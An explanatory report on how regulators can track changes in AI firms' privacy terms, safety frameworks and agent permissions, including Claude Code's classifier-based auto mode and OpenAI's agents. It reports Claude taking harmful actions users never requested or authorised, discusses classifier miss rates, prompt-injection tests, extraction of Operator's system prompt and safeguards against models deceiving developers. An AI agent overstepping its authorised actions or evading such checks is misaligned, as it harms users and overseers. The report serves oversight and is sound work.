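Tao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, a public archive that saves web pages at irregular intervals, so they could often tell only that an edit was made between two captures. Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, captures documents on a schedule. Its generative AI collection has captured 56 documents from 12 services twice a day since 11 November 2025, always in English and from a server in Bremen, Germany.

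The fixed location matters because firms publish different policies for different countries. On 5 May 2026 the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed clauses on advertisers' data from its privacy policy, and warned users about the loss. On 11 May it logged similar clauses as new. Its entry *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026) lists them as removed again on 27 May, and its *Change record* (2026) lists the same removal on 12 June. Both entries count two sentences added, six removed and ten modified. The tracker was probably fetching the American policy on some days and another country's on others, since OpenAI is unlikely to have made the same edit twice and the "new" text without the clauses referred to South Korean users.

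Other alerts are accurate but trivial. A log entry for OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) records that two web addresses lost their final slash. Readers will soon ignore a watchdog that publishes every alert, and they will stop trusting it if it publishes a false alarm, so someone should compare the two versions before announcing a change.

### Anthropic's consumer terms, August 2025

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, told users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) that it wanted to train its models on their chats. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business customers. Writing for Open Terms Archive, Wheeler (2025) compared the old and new policies in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The baseline for retention is an older notice in which Anthropic set the default at 30 days.

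| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats and coding sessions | Only if the user switched it on | Unless the user switches it off |
| How long Anthropic keeps chats | 30 days by default | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Existing chats | Under the old terms | Under the old terms until the user resumes them |
| Device location | Not in the list of data collected automatically | In the list |

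Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, whereas Wheeler called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are defensible. Existing users had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude, but the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On", according to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, from the Indian accountants' institute ICAI. Anyone who clicked the button without touching the switch agreed to training and to a retention period about 60 times as long. Few users may have turned the switch off. In an earlier survey of 211 chatbot users, cited by Tao and colleagues, only 7 percent had opted out of training.

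Wheeler also noted that Anthropic could still process flagged conversations and feedback from users who opted out. Tao and colleagues had already found that Anthropic used flagged conversations for training under its earlier policy, so an auditor who read only the new text could easily have mistaken an old practice for an expansion.

Anthropic later changed the announcement. On 17 September a law firm's note, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), listed 28 September as the deadline for users to decide. Anthropic's page is still dated 28 August but now gives the deadline as 8 October. Anthropic disclosed the postponement in its public log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, so nothing suggests concealment, but a reader who saw only today's announcement would get the original deadline wrong. Wheeler gives the effective date as 25 September, which matches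 neither deadline and is a reason to check summaries against Anthropic's own text.

Wheeler lists location among the data collected automatically, but according to the log, Anthropic uses a device's location when the user chooses to share it. Testing the app could show what it actually sends, which neither text establishes.

This was one large change, and Anthropic announced it. The company did not apply the new terms to all the data it already held, which is what the FTC objected to Gateway doing. Resumed chats are a weakness, because a user who reopens a long conversation from before the change brings it under the new terms.

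Anthropic's log lists seven updates between December 2024 and July 2026 and links to every previous policy, so anyone can compare the first with the last. Anthropic describes three of the updates as minor, and an auditor should check whether they are. The promise in the July 2026 entry that "Claude remains ad-free" is also worth saving.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI expanded its advertising in smaller steps. The baseline is *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which the company published on 16 January. OpenAI planned to test ads in the United States with logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. It promised to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, never sell them users' data, let people turn off personalisation, and always offer a way to avoid ads.

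OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records the launch and the first expansions. The company's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* cover later steps. The trade site PPC Land (2026) reported when ads were extended to logged-out users and described the new US privacy policy.

| Date in 2026 | Change | January plan |
|---|---|---|
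| 9 February | OpenAI starts the test, matching ads to the current topic, past chats and past interactions with ads. | Ads based on the current conversation |
| 23 April | People who are not logged in start to see ads. | Logged-in adults only |
| 30 April | The US privacy policy covers purchase data that OpenAI receives from advertisers. | No mention of data from advertisers |
| 11 August | Ads have launched in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. | A test in the United States |
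| 5 October | OpenAI adds a visual format and expands its measurement partnerships. | Sponsored items below answers |
| 21 October | Ads are available in 89 countries. | A test in the United States |

Of the cases so far, this one is closest to the invented email assistant. Each row is a modest step from the row above it, but together the steps turned a limited US test into a worldwide advertising business that draws on past conversations and advertisers' purchase records. OpenAI expanded the program openly, though. It published most of the steps itself, and in January it described the plan as a start and said it would refine how ads appeared.

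The January promises also still hold, at least literally. As PPC Land points out, OpenAI still says that it doesn't sell users' data and that advertisers receive only aggregate results. But the purchase data flows from advertisers to OpenAI, which the promises did not address. An auditor who checked each promise could find no breach and miss the change, as with Google's DoubleClick promise.

The reasons for the expansion are harder to establish. In March, OpenAI justified the next phase by reporting that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that users dismissed few of them. A justified improvement needs this kind of evidence, but OpenAI collected it itself and gave no figures. It also had a strong commercial motive. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August.

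A second change in the 30 April policy concerned ads for OpenAI's own products on other companies' sites. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* compared the new text with a copy saved earlier that month. In the old version, OpenAI denied sharing personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising", but in the new one it said it might share limited data with marketing partners and acknowledged that some state laws call this targeted advertising. OpenAI emailed users about the change, and a spokesperson told WIRED that the update was meant to "clarify how this works". The update did more than clarify, because it permitted something the old text had ruled out. The spokesperson was right, however, that OpenAI had not started sharing conversations with these partners.

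WIRED also noticed that OpenAI had deleted a promise not to use sensitive data to infer users' characteristics. OpenAI called the deletion an error and put a similar sentence in a different paragraph. The gap seems to have been brief, so a monthly archive of the page could easily have missed it.

The 10 September version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) links to the previous version. This is helpful, but a reader who follows only that link compares just those two versions.

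OpenAI's separate European policy of 24 August also describes receiving purchase data from advertisers. Press accounts a week later seemed to conflict. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that the ads did not depend on past chats. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reported that they could, and the policy table reproduced in that article explains the difference. Personalised ads draw on past chats and need the user's consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and OpenAI shows them on the legal ground of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The policy also mentions a free version without ads but with additional restrictions.

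### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta made a similar change in one step. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might get ads for hiking boots. It began notifying users on 7 October, ten weeks before the change. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive topics to show ads, and that WhatsApp chats with its AI would stay separate unless the user had linked that account to others. It mentioned tools for adjusting ads and feeds, but no setting that would keep all AI chats out of ad targeting.

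Under the revised policies, Facebook and Instagram would also collect what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages that the user had sent them (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*; Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). The announcement did not mention this. Facebook also removed from its policy an assurance about not sharing identifying information with third parties and details of the information it uses to select ads, though Meta may have moved some of this material to other pages.

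### Safety frameworks

The same comparison works for a developer's promises about dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a baseline. In December 2025 METR counted 12 published frameworks, of which nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records changes to these frameworks and alleged breaches of them on a public tracker called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents four of its cases. These are the accuser's accounts, so a regulator should check them against the frameworks and the firms' replies.

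**Reinterpreted rules.** In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards", though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in METR's comparison, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before such a model is released. The Midas Project argued that these safeguards had to include protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put that protection in place.

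OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It held that the extra safeguards applied only if a model also showed long-range autonomy. Gallagher adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure this. OpenAI may sincerely read the framework this way, but a safeguard offers little protection if it depends on something the firm can't measure. In OpenAI's favour, it chose the stricter classification without firm evidence, and critics who punish only the consequences of that choice may encourage developers to classify the next model lower.

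In July Fortune reported that experts were again questioning OpenAI's use of the same safeguards, this time for models running inside the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training. An auditor should keep the disputed passage because, if a revision adopts OpenAI's reading, a later reader without the original could assume the rule had always meant that.

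On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Either way, Google's first answer was inadequate, because the score had risen sharply and the clause covers increases in performance, not only changes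 to the underlying model.

In August 2025, Gallagher writes, xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. If the framework contained no such exemption, xAI ignored its rule and made the excuse afterwards. METR's comparison suggests xAI could also argue that the threshold was optional, since the first page of its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. A score just under the limit isn't evidence of manipulation, but it is a good reason to repeat the test independently.

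Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not meet the required safeguards. METR's December baseline lists version 2.2 among the frameworks that set conditions for halting both development and release. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic staff gave two reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Kaplan's reason fits Barkett and colleagues' warning about revisions that follow competition instead of new safety information. Karnofsky's is a better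 argument for a change, since a rule that gives a firm a reason to misjudge its own tests can do harm. But his argument could equally have justified having someone outside the firm judge the tests.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The legal duty to publish and justify material changes probably applies to the framework, so Anthropic could weaken the voluntary policy without triggering that duty. A regulator that tracked only the framework would have missed the more important revision, which was to the voluntary policy.

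The four cases differ in size as well as kind. Anthropic's rewrite was large and public, and anyone comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0 could find it. xAI's departure was also large, and anyone who compared the score with the threshold could see it. Google's update was a smaller step, a new version of an existing mode under the same name. OpenAI's reinterpretation was the hardest to notice, because OpenAI announced the safeguards in the introduction to its safety report and, according to Gallagher, put the qualification on page 29. A program comparing successive framework texts would have flagged only Anthropic's change, because the other three disputes concerned how firms applied rules they had not edited.

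### Changes that leave no trace in the text

A vague policy may already permit the new practice. Tao and colleagues found that in 2025 about 75 percent of sentences in the providers' policies contained at least one word such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81 percent in 2023. Counting words is a crude measure, since "may" is sometimes the accurate word. But if the email firm had written at launch that it used messages "to improve our services", it could have begun training on them without changing its policy. The baseline record should therefore include the firm's written answer as well as its policy.

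Firms also move details into linked documents. Mistral moved its information on outside suppliers to a separate "Trust Center", and xAI moved Europeans' privacy rights to an addendum. Comparing versions of the main policy then shows a deletion but misses any later edits to the linked page. OpenAI's privacy policy links to a help page, where OpenAI explains that it may share cookie identifiers, internet addresses and scrambled versions of email addresses or phone numbers with its marketing partners. The page gives its date only as "Updated: 3 days ago", so readers of an archived copy can't work out the update date unless they know when it was captured. An auditor should search all the linked pages for a missing sentence before reporting that the firm has withdrawn it.

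A company's conduct can also change while its documents stay the same, as happened at Uber and Gateway. Even an accurate policy may omit the most important setting. OpenAI's new policy text stated that sharing data with marketing partners depended on users' choices, but did not state whether sharing was on by default. WIRED had to check the settings of four accounts to find that it was on by default for the two free ones and off for the two paid ones.

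## Measuring what agents are allowed to do

Agents' permissions are even harder to check than the single ChatGPT setting that WIRED investigated. A developer's help pages list the permissions users can grant, but outsiders rarely know which ones users have granted.

An agent's permissions can expand in three ways. A developer can change a default. Users can switch off approval prompts, or write rules that approve whole types of action in advance. Organisations that deploy an agent can connect it to more of their systems, then leave the connections in place after they are no longer needed.

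An investigator can track an agent's default permissions by opening a new account at every release. Following the same accounts while the default stays fixed shows what permissions users grant by themselves. For an organisation, the investigator can compare lists of its connections from two dates. Measuring these separately helps because a combined figure, such as the share of actions that no person approved, doesn't show whose decision changed it.

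### Claude Code's automated approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, so a mistake can destroy work or publish private code. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the agent was originally read-only by default and asked before changing files or running commands, except for a few safe commands. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative on 24 March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and announced the later changes to the default in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) and DEV Community's *Claude Code v2.1.158* record two steps in between.

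| Date in 2026 | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode appears as a research preview. | Team plan users who switch it on |
| 18–22 May | The Pro plan gains auto mode. | Pro users who switch it on |
| 30 May | Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms gain auto mode. | Cloud customers who switch it on |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available. | Anyone who switches it on |
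| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions. | Pro, Max and Team users who have set no other default |
| Late October | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions in most Claude apps. | Pro, Max and Team users |

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the August default took effect on the announced day. By early December, the latest versions of Claude Code started terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

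In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews actions before they run and blocks those it judges to be risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the classifier "a substitute for a human approver". After a block, Claude usually looks for another route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

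The agent can reach the same files and systems as before, so a record of its reach alone would not show the change. A record of approvals also needs to show whether a person approved an action, software approved it, or it ran without either. Anthropic lists the actions that skip the classifier in auto mode. Claude Code still doesn't automatically approve a few others, such as deleting folders it recognises as critical.

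Anthropic announced these steps openly, but its advice changed along the way. In March it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. It said the mode was meant for people who were already bypassing permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. In its August announcement, Anthropic dropped the advice about isolated environments and recommended manual review only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

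### Anthropic's evidence for the change

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts and argued that many users were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they objected when a question seemed to deserve thought.

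To test users' attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. Its published figures imply this breakdown:

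| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89 percent. Together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

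This is good evidence that routine approval offers weak protection, but it probably exaggerates how weak. The testers were working in an artificial environment, where an error couldn't destroy their own code. A classifier may also recognise a clearly dangerous command more easily than one whose danger depends on what the user meant. In March Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17 percent). Anthropic conceded that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression". The company has since strengthened the classifier, so the March figure may be out of date.

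Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. In 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions it studied, Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. An action counted as seriously harmful if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 covers damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

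These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and used a model to grade them. Auto mode was also still optional, and people who chose it early may have had different habits or work, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap.

Anthropic commissioned two further tests from outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran simulated attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so the result is limited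 evidence about auto mode.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and it benefits when customers can leave the agent working. But it published its test conditions and some unfavourable results, so others can criticise them. A regulator could repeat the tester study with experienced programmers working on their own projects, because their performance would help show whether the new default was justified.

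### What users grant by themselves

Many users had loosened their permissions before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reported that about 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost anything.

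For these users, auto mode can mean more checking, because it suspends the broadest rules while it runs and the classifier checks commands that would otherwise have run without review. The August change automatically switched only people who had never chosen a default. Those who had saved a different one, including a bypass, received at most a one-time invitation to switch. As a result, some careful users who relied on the original prompts lost them automatically, while some users with no protection had to opt in to the new check.

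Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so the rise came from users' own choices.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but it doesn't show whether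 anyone was paying attention during uninterrupted turns.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Average users may never come to trust the agent as much. People who had a bad experience may also have left early, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

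Since August, the same measure has been a much weaker indicator of users' trust, because a session without manual approval may now reflect either a user's decision or Anthropic's default. A regulator that wants to track that trust should keep the February figures as a baseline and ask Anthropic to report separately on people who changed the setting themselves.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's sequence is harder to follow because it runs through several products. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes the baseline, an agent that used its own web browser. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan. The agent asked the user to take over when a site needed a password or payment details, and it asked for approval before placing any order or sending any email. The user had to supervise it closely on email and financial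 sites, and OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions.

Johann Rehberger obtained the instructions that OpenAI gave Operator, and Willison (2025) published extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The instructions told the agent to get final confirmation before actions including purchases, deletions, messages, appointments and moving files. These instructions are a more precise baseline than a product announcement.

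In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with other tools as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent still paused on sensitive sites if the user left the conversation. OpenAI also disabled the agent's access to ChatGPT's memory and limited the network requests the agent could make from a command line. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these three restrictions. That October it launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that could not run code in the browser, download files or reach other apps on the computer, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*.

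The next year's products allowed agents to do more. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced shared agents that run in the cloud and keep working while their users are away. ChatGPT Work followed in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reported that it could click, type and move files across the apps on a person's computer. It can also start a task in response to an event such as an incoming email, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

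| Action | Earlier limit | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending email | Operator asked for approval each time, under the user's supervision. | Users can let ChatGPT take every supported action in a connected app without a prompt. |
| Using files and apps on the user's computer | The Atlas agent could not reach them. | ChatGPT Work can, if the user allows it. |
| Working unattended | ChatGPT agent paused on sensitive sites when the user left. | Workspace agents continue while users are away. |
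| Financial transactions | Operator declined banking transactions, and ChatGPT agent refused transfers between accounts. | Some plugins let users confirm transactions such as asset trades. |

The table compares different products, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI removed a safeguard from any one of them. Sending email through a direct connection to Gmail may be safer than letting an agent click around a web page. An asset trade that the user confirms is different from an account transfer, so the last row doesn't show that OpenAI now allows transfers. In each case, users or their organisations choose whether to grant the wider permission. Still, a person who moved from Operator to the current products could hand over actions that OpenAI once insisted on supervising.

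Some changes are hard to see from outside. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reduced the Atlas agent's "laziness", making it more persistent on jobs such as working through hundreds of emails. The agent then worked unattended for longer, but its permissions stayed the same.

In March OpenAI changed how its models decide when to ask for confirmation. It had previously trained a single set of rules into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the model now follows OpenAI's written policy for high-risk actions, and that developers building on it can supply their own confirmation rules. This lets OpenAI correct a bad rule quickly and lets developers set stricter ones. But two products built on the same model may now ask for approval at different points, and the rules for either can change without a new model, so an auditor has to record each product's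 rules as well as its model version.

### Connections inside customer organisations

An agent's reach also depends on the systems its customers connect to it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and made auto mode the default. Garner also connected it to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, which businesses use for customer records, support requests and large datasets. A tool for programmers can therefore reach a whole company's records within a few months. Anthropic published this customer story as advertising, and nothing in it suggests a problem at Garner.

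OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* show how connections can accumulate. In September 2026 OpenAI let team owners enable a shared connection, so members no longer had to connect their own accounts. The connected account determines what a task can see and do, so connecting a senior employee's account could give the team's tasks wider access than some members have. In October OpenAI began letting administrators install up to 25 plugins at a time. It also turned on ChatGPT's access to Microsoft Word by default, although administrators could switch it off.

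Withdrawing access can take more deliberate effort than granting it. When OpenAI redesigned the page on which administrators control outside applications' access, existing approvals stayed in effect. If an administrator switches off file sharing from ChatGPT's library, members can't share anything new, but people keep access to files already shared with them. There are good reasons to keep existing approvals, since cancelling them all during a redesign could break work that people depend on. But an approval can then last for years because nobody has a reason to look at it.

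OpenAI has also added controls that help limit access. The redesigned page puts outside applications' access in one place, and several new permissions are off by default. OpenAI's notes don't give the number of connections customers have abandoned, so the scale of the problem is unknown. A regulator could ask a sample of organisations when each connection was last used and whether the person who approved it still works there.

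Old connections can also become riskier when a developer changes a default. Suppose a company connects the invented email assistant to its payroll system for one project, at a time when every action needs approval, and leaves the connection in place after the project ends. If the developer later makes automatic actions the default, the assistant can change payroll records without approval. The company approved the connection and the developer approved the new default, but neither considered the two together.

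### What a regulator could ask for

Regulators could request five figures from developers and large deployers, and each can mislead.

The share of actions that run without approval is the most direct measure, but a large number of harmless actions can hide an important change. Suppose the email assistant performs 10,000 actions a day, of which 9,900 are searches, which never need approval, and 100 are emails, which always do. The share without approval is 99 percent. If the firm then allows automatic sending, the share rises by only one point, to 100 percent, although people have gone from checking every email to checking none. The regulator should ask for separate figures for sending, deleting, paying and sharing, each divided into actions that a person approved, actions that software approved and actions that nobody checked.

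Even a developer may not know how often a person is involved in agents' actions. Anthropic used a model to estimate that, in a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73 percent had a human in the loop. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic found that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 percent, seemed irreversible.

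The approval rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts, and it is hard to compare over time. Anthropic put the rate for Claude Code at 93 percent in March and 97 percent in August, so if it measured both the same way, the share of prompts that users rejected more than halved. The rate also excludes people who bypass the prompts. If a classifier takes over the routine decisions, the remaining prompts may involve more doubtful actions, which would lower the approval rate even if users were no more careful. Planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic's vendor did, measures attention better, provided that participants agree to be tested.

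Unattended run time measures how long an agent works before a person has a chance to step in. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, while the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. An average would have hidden this growth. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as many new users arrived. A faster model can also do more in less time, so run time may fall while the agent's independence grows. Because a long run may be harmless and an agent can make a payment in a second, the regulator should also ask how many consequential actions an agent takes between human decisions.

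The number of new connections is a poor measure of what they allow. Read access to a lunch menu counts the same as write access to payroll, and a connection that serves a whole team may count only once. The number of ways data can end up in the wrong place also grows faster than the number of connections. An agent that can read from and write to four systems can move data along 12 routes, because it can take data from each system to three others. With eight systems, there are 56 routes. A useful report would list each connection's permissions, owner and last use, and count removals separately from additions.

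The number of refusals a developer has lifted is the closest measure of boundary pushing, but developers tend to announce that a product can do a new task without mentioning that an older product refused it. Products can also refuse a task less consistently without anyone lifting the refusal. OpenAI trained both Operator and ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. In OpenAI's published tests, one version of Operator refused 98 percent of these tasks and ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent, although transfers were still against the rules. A regulator should run a fixed set of test requests on every new version, and keep using the same set when one product replaces another.

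The regulator could check the developer's figures against data that some deployers hold. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, measured run time and supervision from activity records that Claude Code produces for its customers. When deployers build their own agents, they may be the only ones able to reconstruct a whole task, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests that such agents send it.

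Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its tester study supports the case against requiring approval for every action, since most people approved a dangerous command when it appeared among routine ones. Whether people can monitor and intervene effectively needs separate evidence. A regulator could ask how often users noticed a harmful action while it was still reversible. Interruption and approval rates don't measure this.

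## Finding conduct that firms do not publish

A developer's own figures cover only conduct that it has noticed and is willing to report. To find other conduct, a regulator has five main sources of evidence. Researchers can test a product without the firm's knowledge, and employees can speak up without its consent. Incident reports, supervision and required assessments depend more on the firm, and an assessor may rely largely on what the firm's managers say.

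### Outside technical tests

Android phones keep apps and the web browser apart, so an app shouldn't learn which websites the phone's owner visits. In June 2025 a group of European researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian search company Yandex had both found a way around this separation. It worked in four steps:

1. The user installs an app such as Facebook, Instagram or Yandex Maps. The app listens on a local port, a numbered channel for messages from other software on the same phone. Android apps can do this without any permission, as Girish, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android*, point out.
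2. The user opens a browser and visits a site that contains Meta Pixel or Yandex Metrica, tracking scripts that many site owners install.
3. The script passes cookies or other browser data to the app through "localhost", an address at which a device sends messages to itself.
4. The app knows the user's account or the phone's advertising identifier, so the firm can connect the website visit to it.

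*Bridges to Self*, by Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, found that this tracking worked even if people cleared their cookies, browsed in Incognito mode or reset their advertising identifier. The scripts also contacted the apps before users accepted a site's cookie banner.

The researchers found the method by automatically visiting large numbers of websites from the United States and the EU and analysing the Android apps. A regulator could repeat the test on a few sites with an ordinary phone, but would need to record the traffic inside the phone. Monitoring the office network would not capture the third step, because that message never leaves the device.

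Meta had used the method since September 2024 and Yandex since 2017, according to Daring Fireball's *Meta and Yandex Have Both Been De-Anonymizing Android Users* (2025). Detection took about nine months for Meta and eight years for Yandex. Meta's script stopped contacting localhost on the day of the disclosure, according to PPC Land's *Meta halts covert Android tracking following research disclosure* (2025). Meta said it had paused the feature while it discussed with Google a "potential miscommunication" about Google's policies. Because a firm can switch off a practice within hours, a tester should save the evidence before contacting it.

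This kind of test can't follow data beyond the phone. The test showed that the apps could link browsing to identities, but not what either firm did with the linked records or who had approved the practice. A result that shows no tracking also goes out of date. Browser makers released patches and are introducing a permission for local connections, but Vlummens and colleagues have already found two ways around that permission.

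A chatbot is harder to test because its developer can change the model on its own servers without touching the app. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to record what models refuse over time. About every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, using the same version of each page every time. Because Wikipedia's tone is encyclopedic, a refusal is more likely to be due to the topic than to offensive wording.

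AI Watchman recorded GPT-5 refusing 1.2 percent of requests, compared with 3.9 percent for the older GPT-4.1, which confirmed a change that OpenAI had announced. It also recorded unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon afterwards.

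These percentages come from at most ten pages per topic. GPT-5's increase on abortion amounted to two pages, and the increase on Israel was at most four. Models can also respond differently to identical requests, so Dai and colleagues investigated the abortion result by running four pages another 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular tests | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
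| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 (the other 12 responses evaded the request) |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (an unrelated control) | Not refused | 0 |

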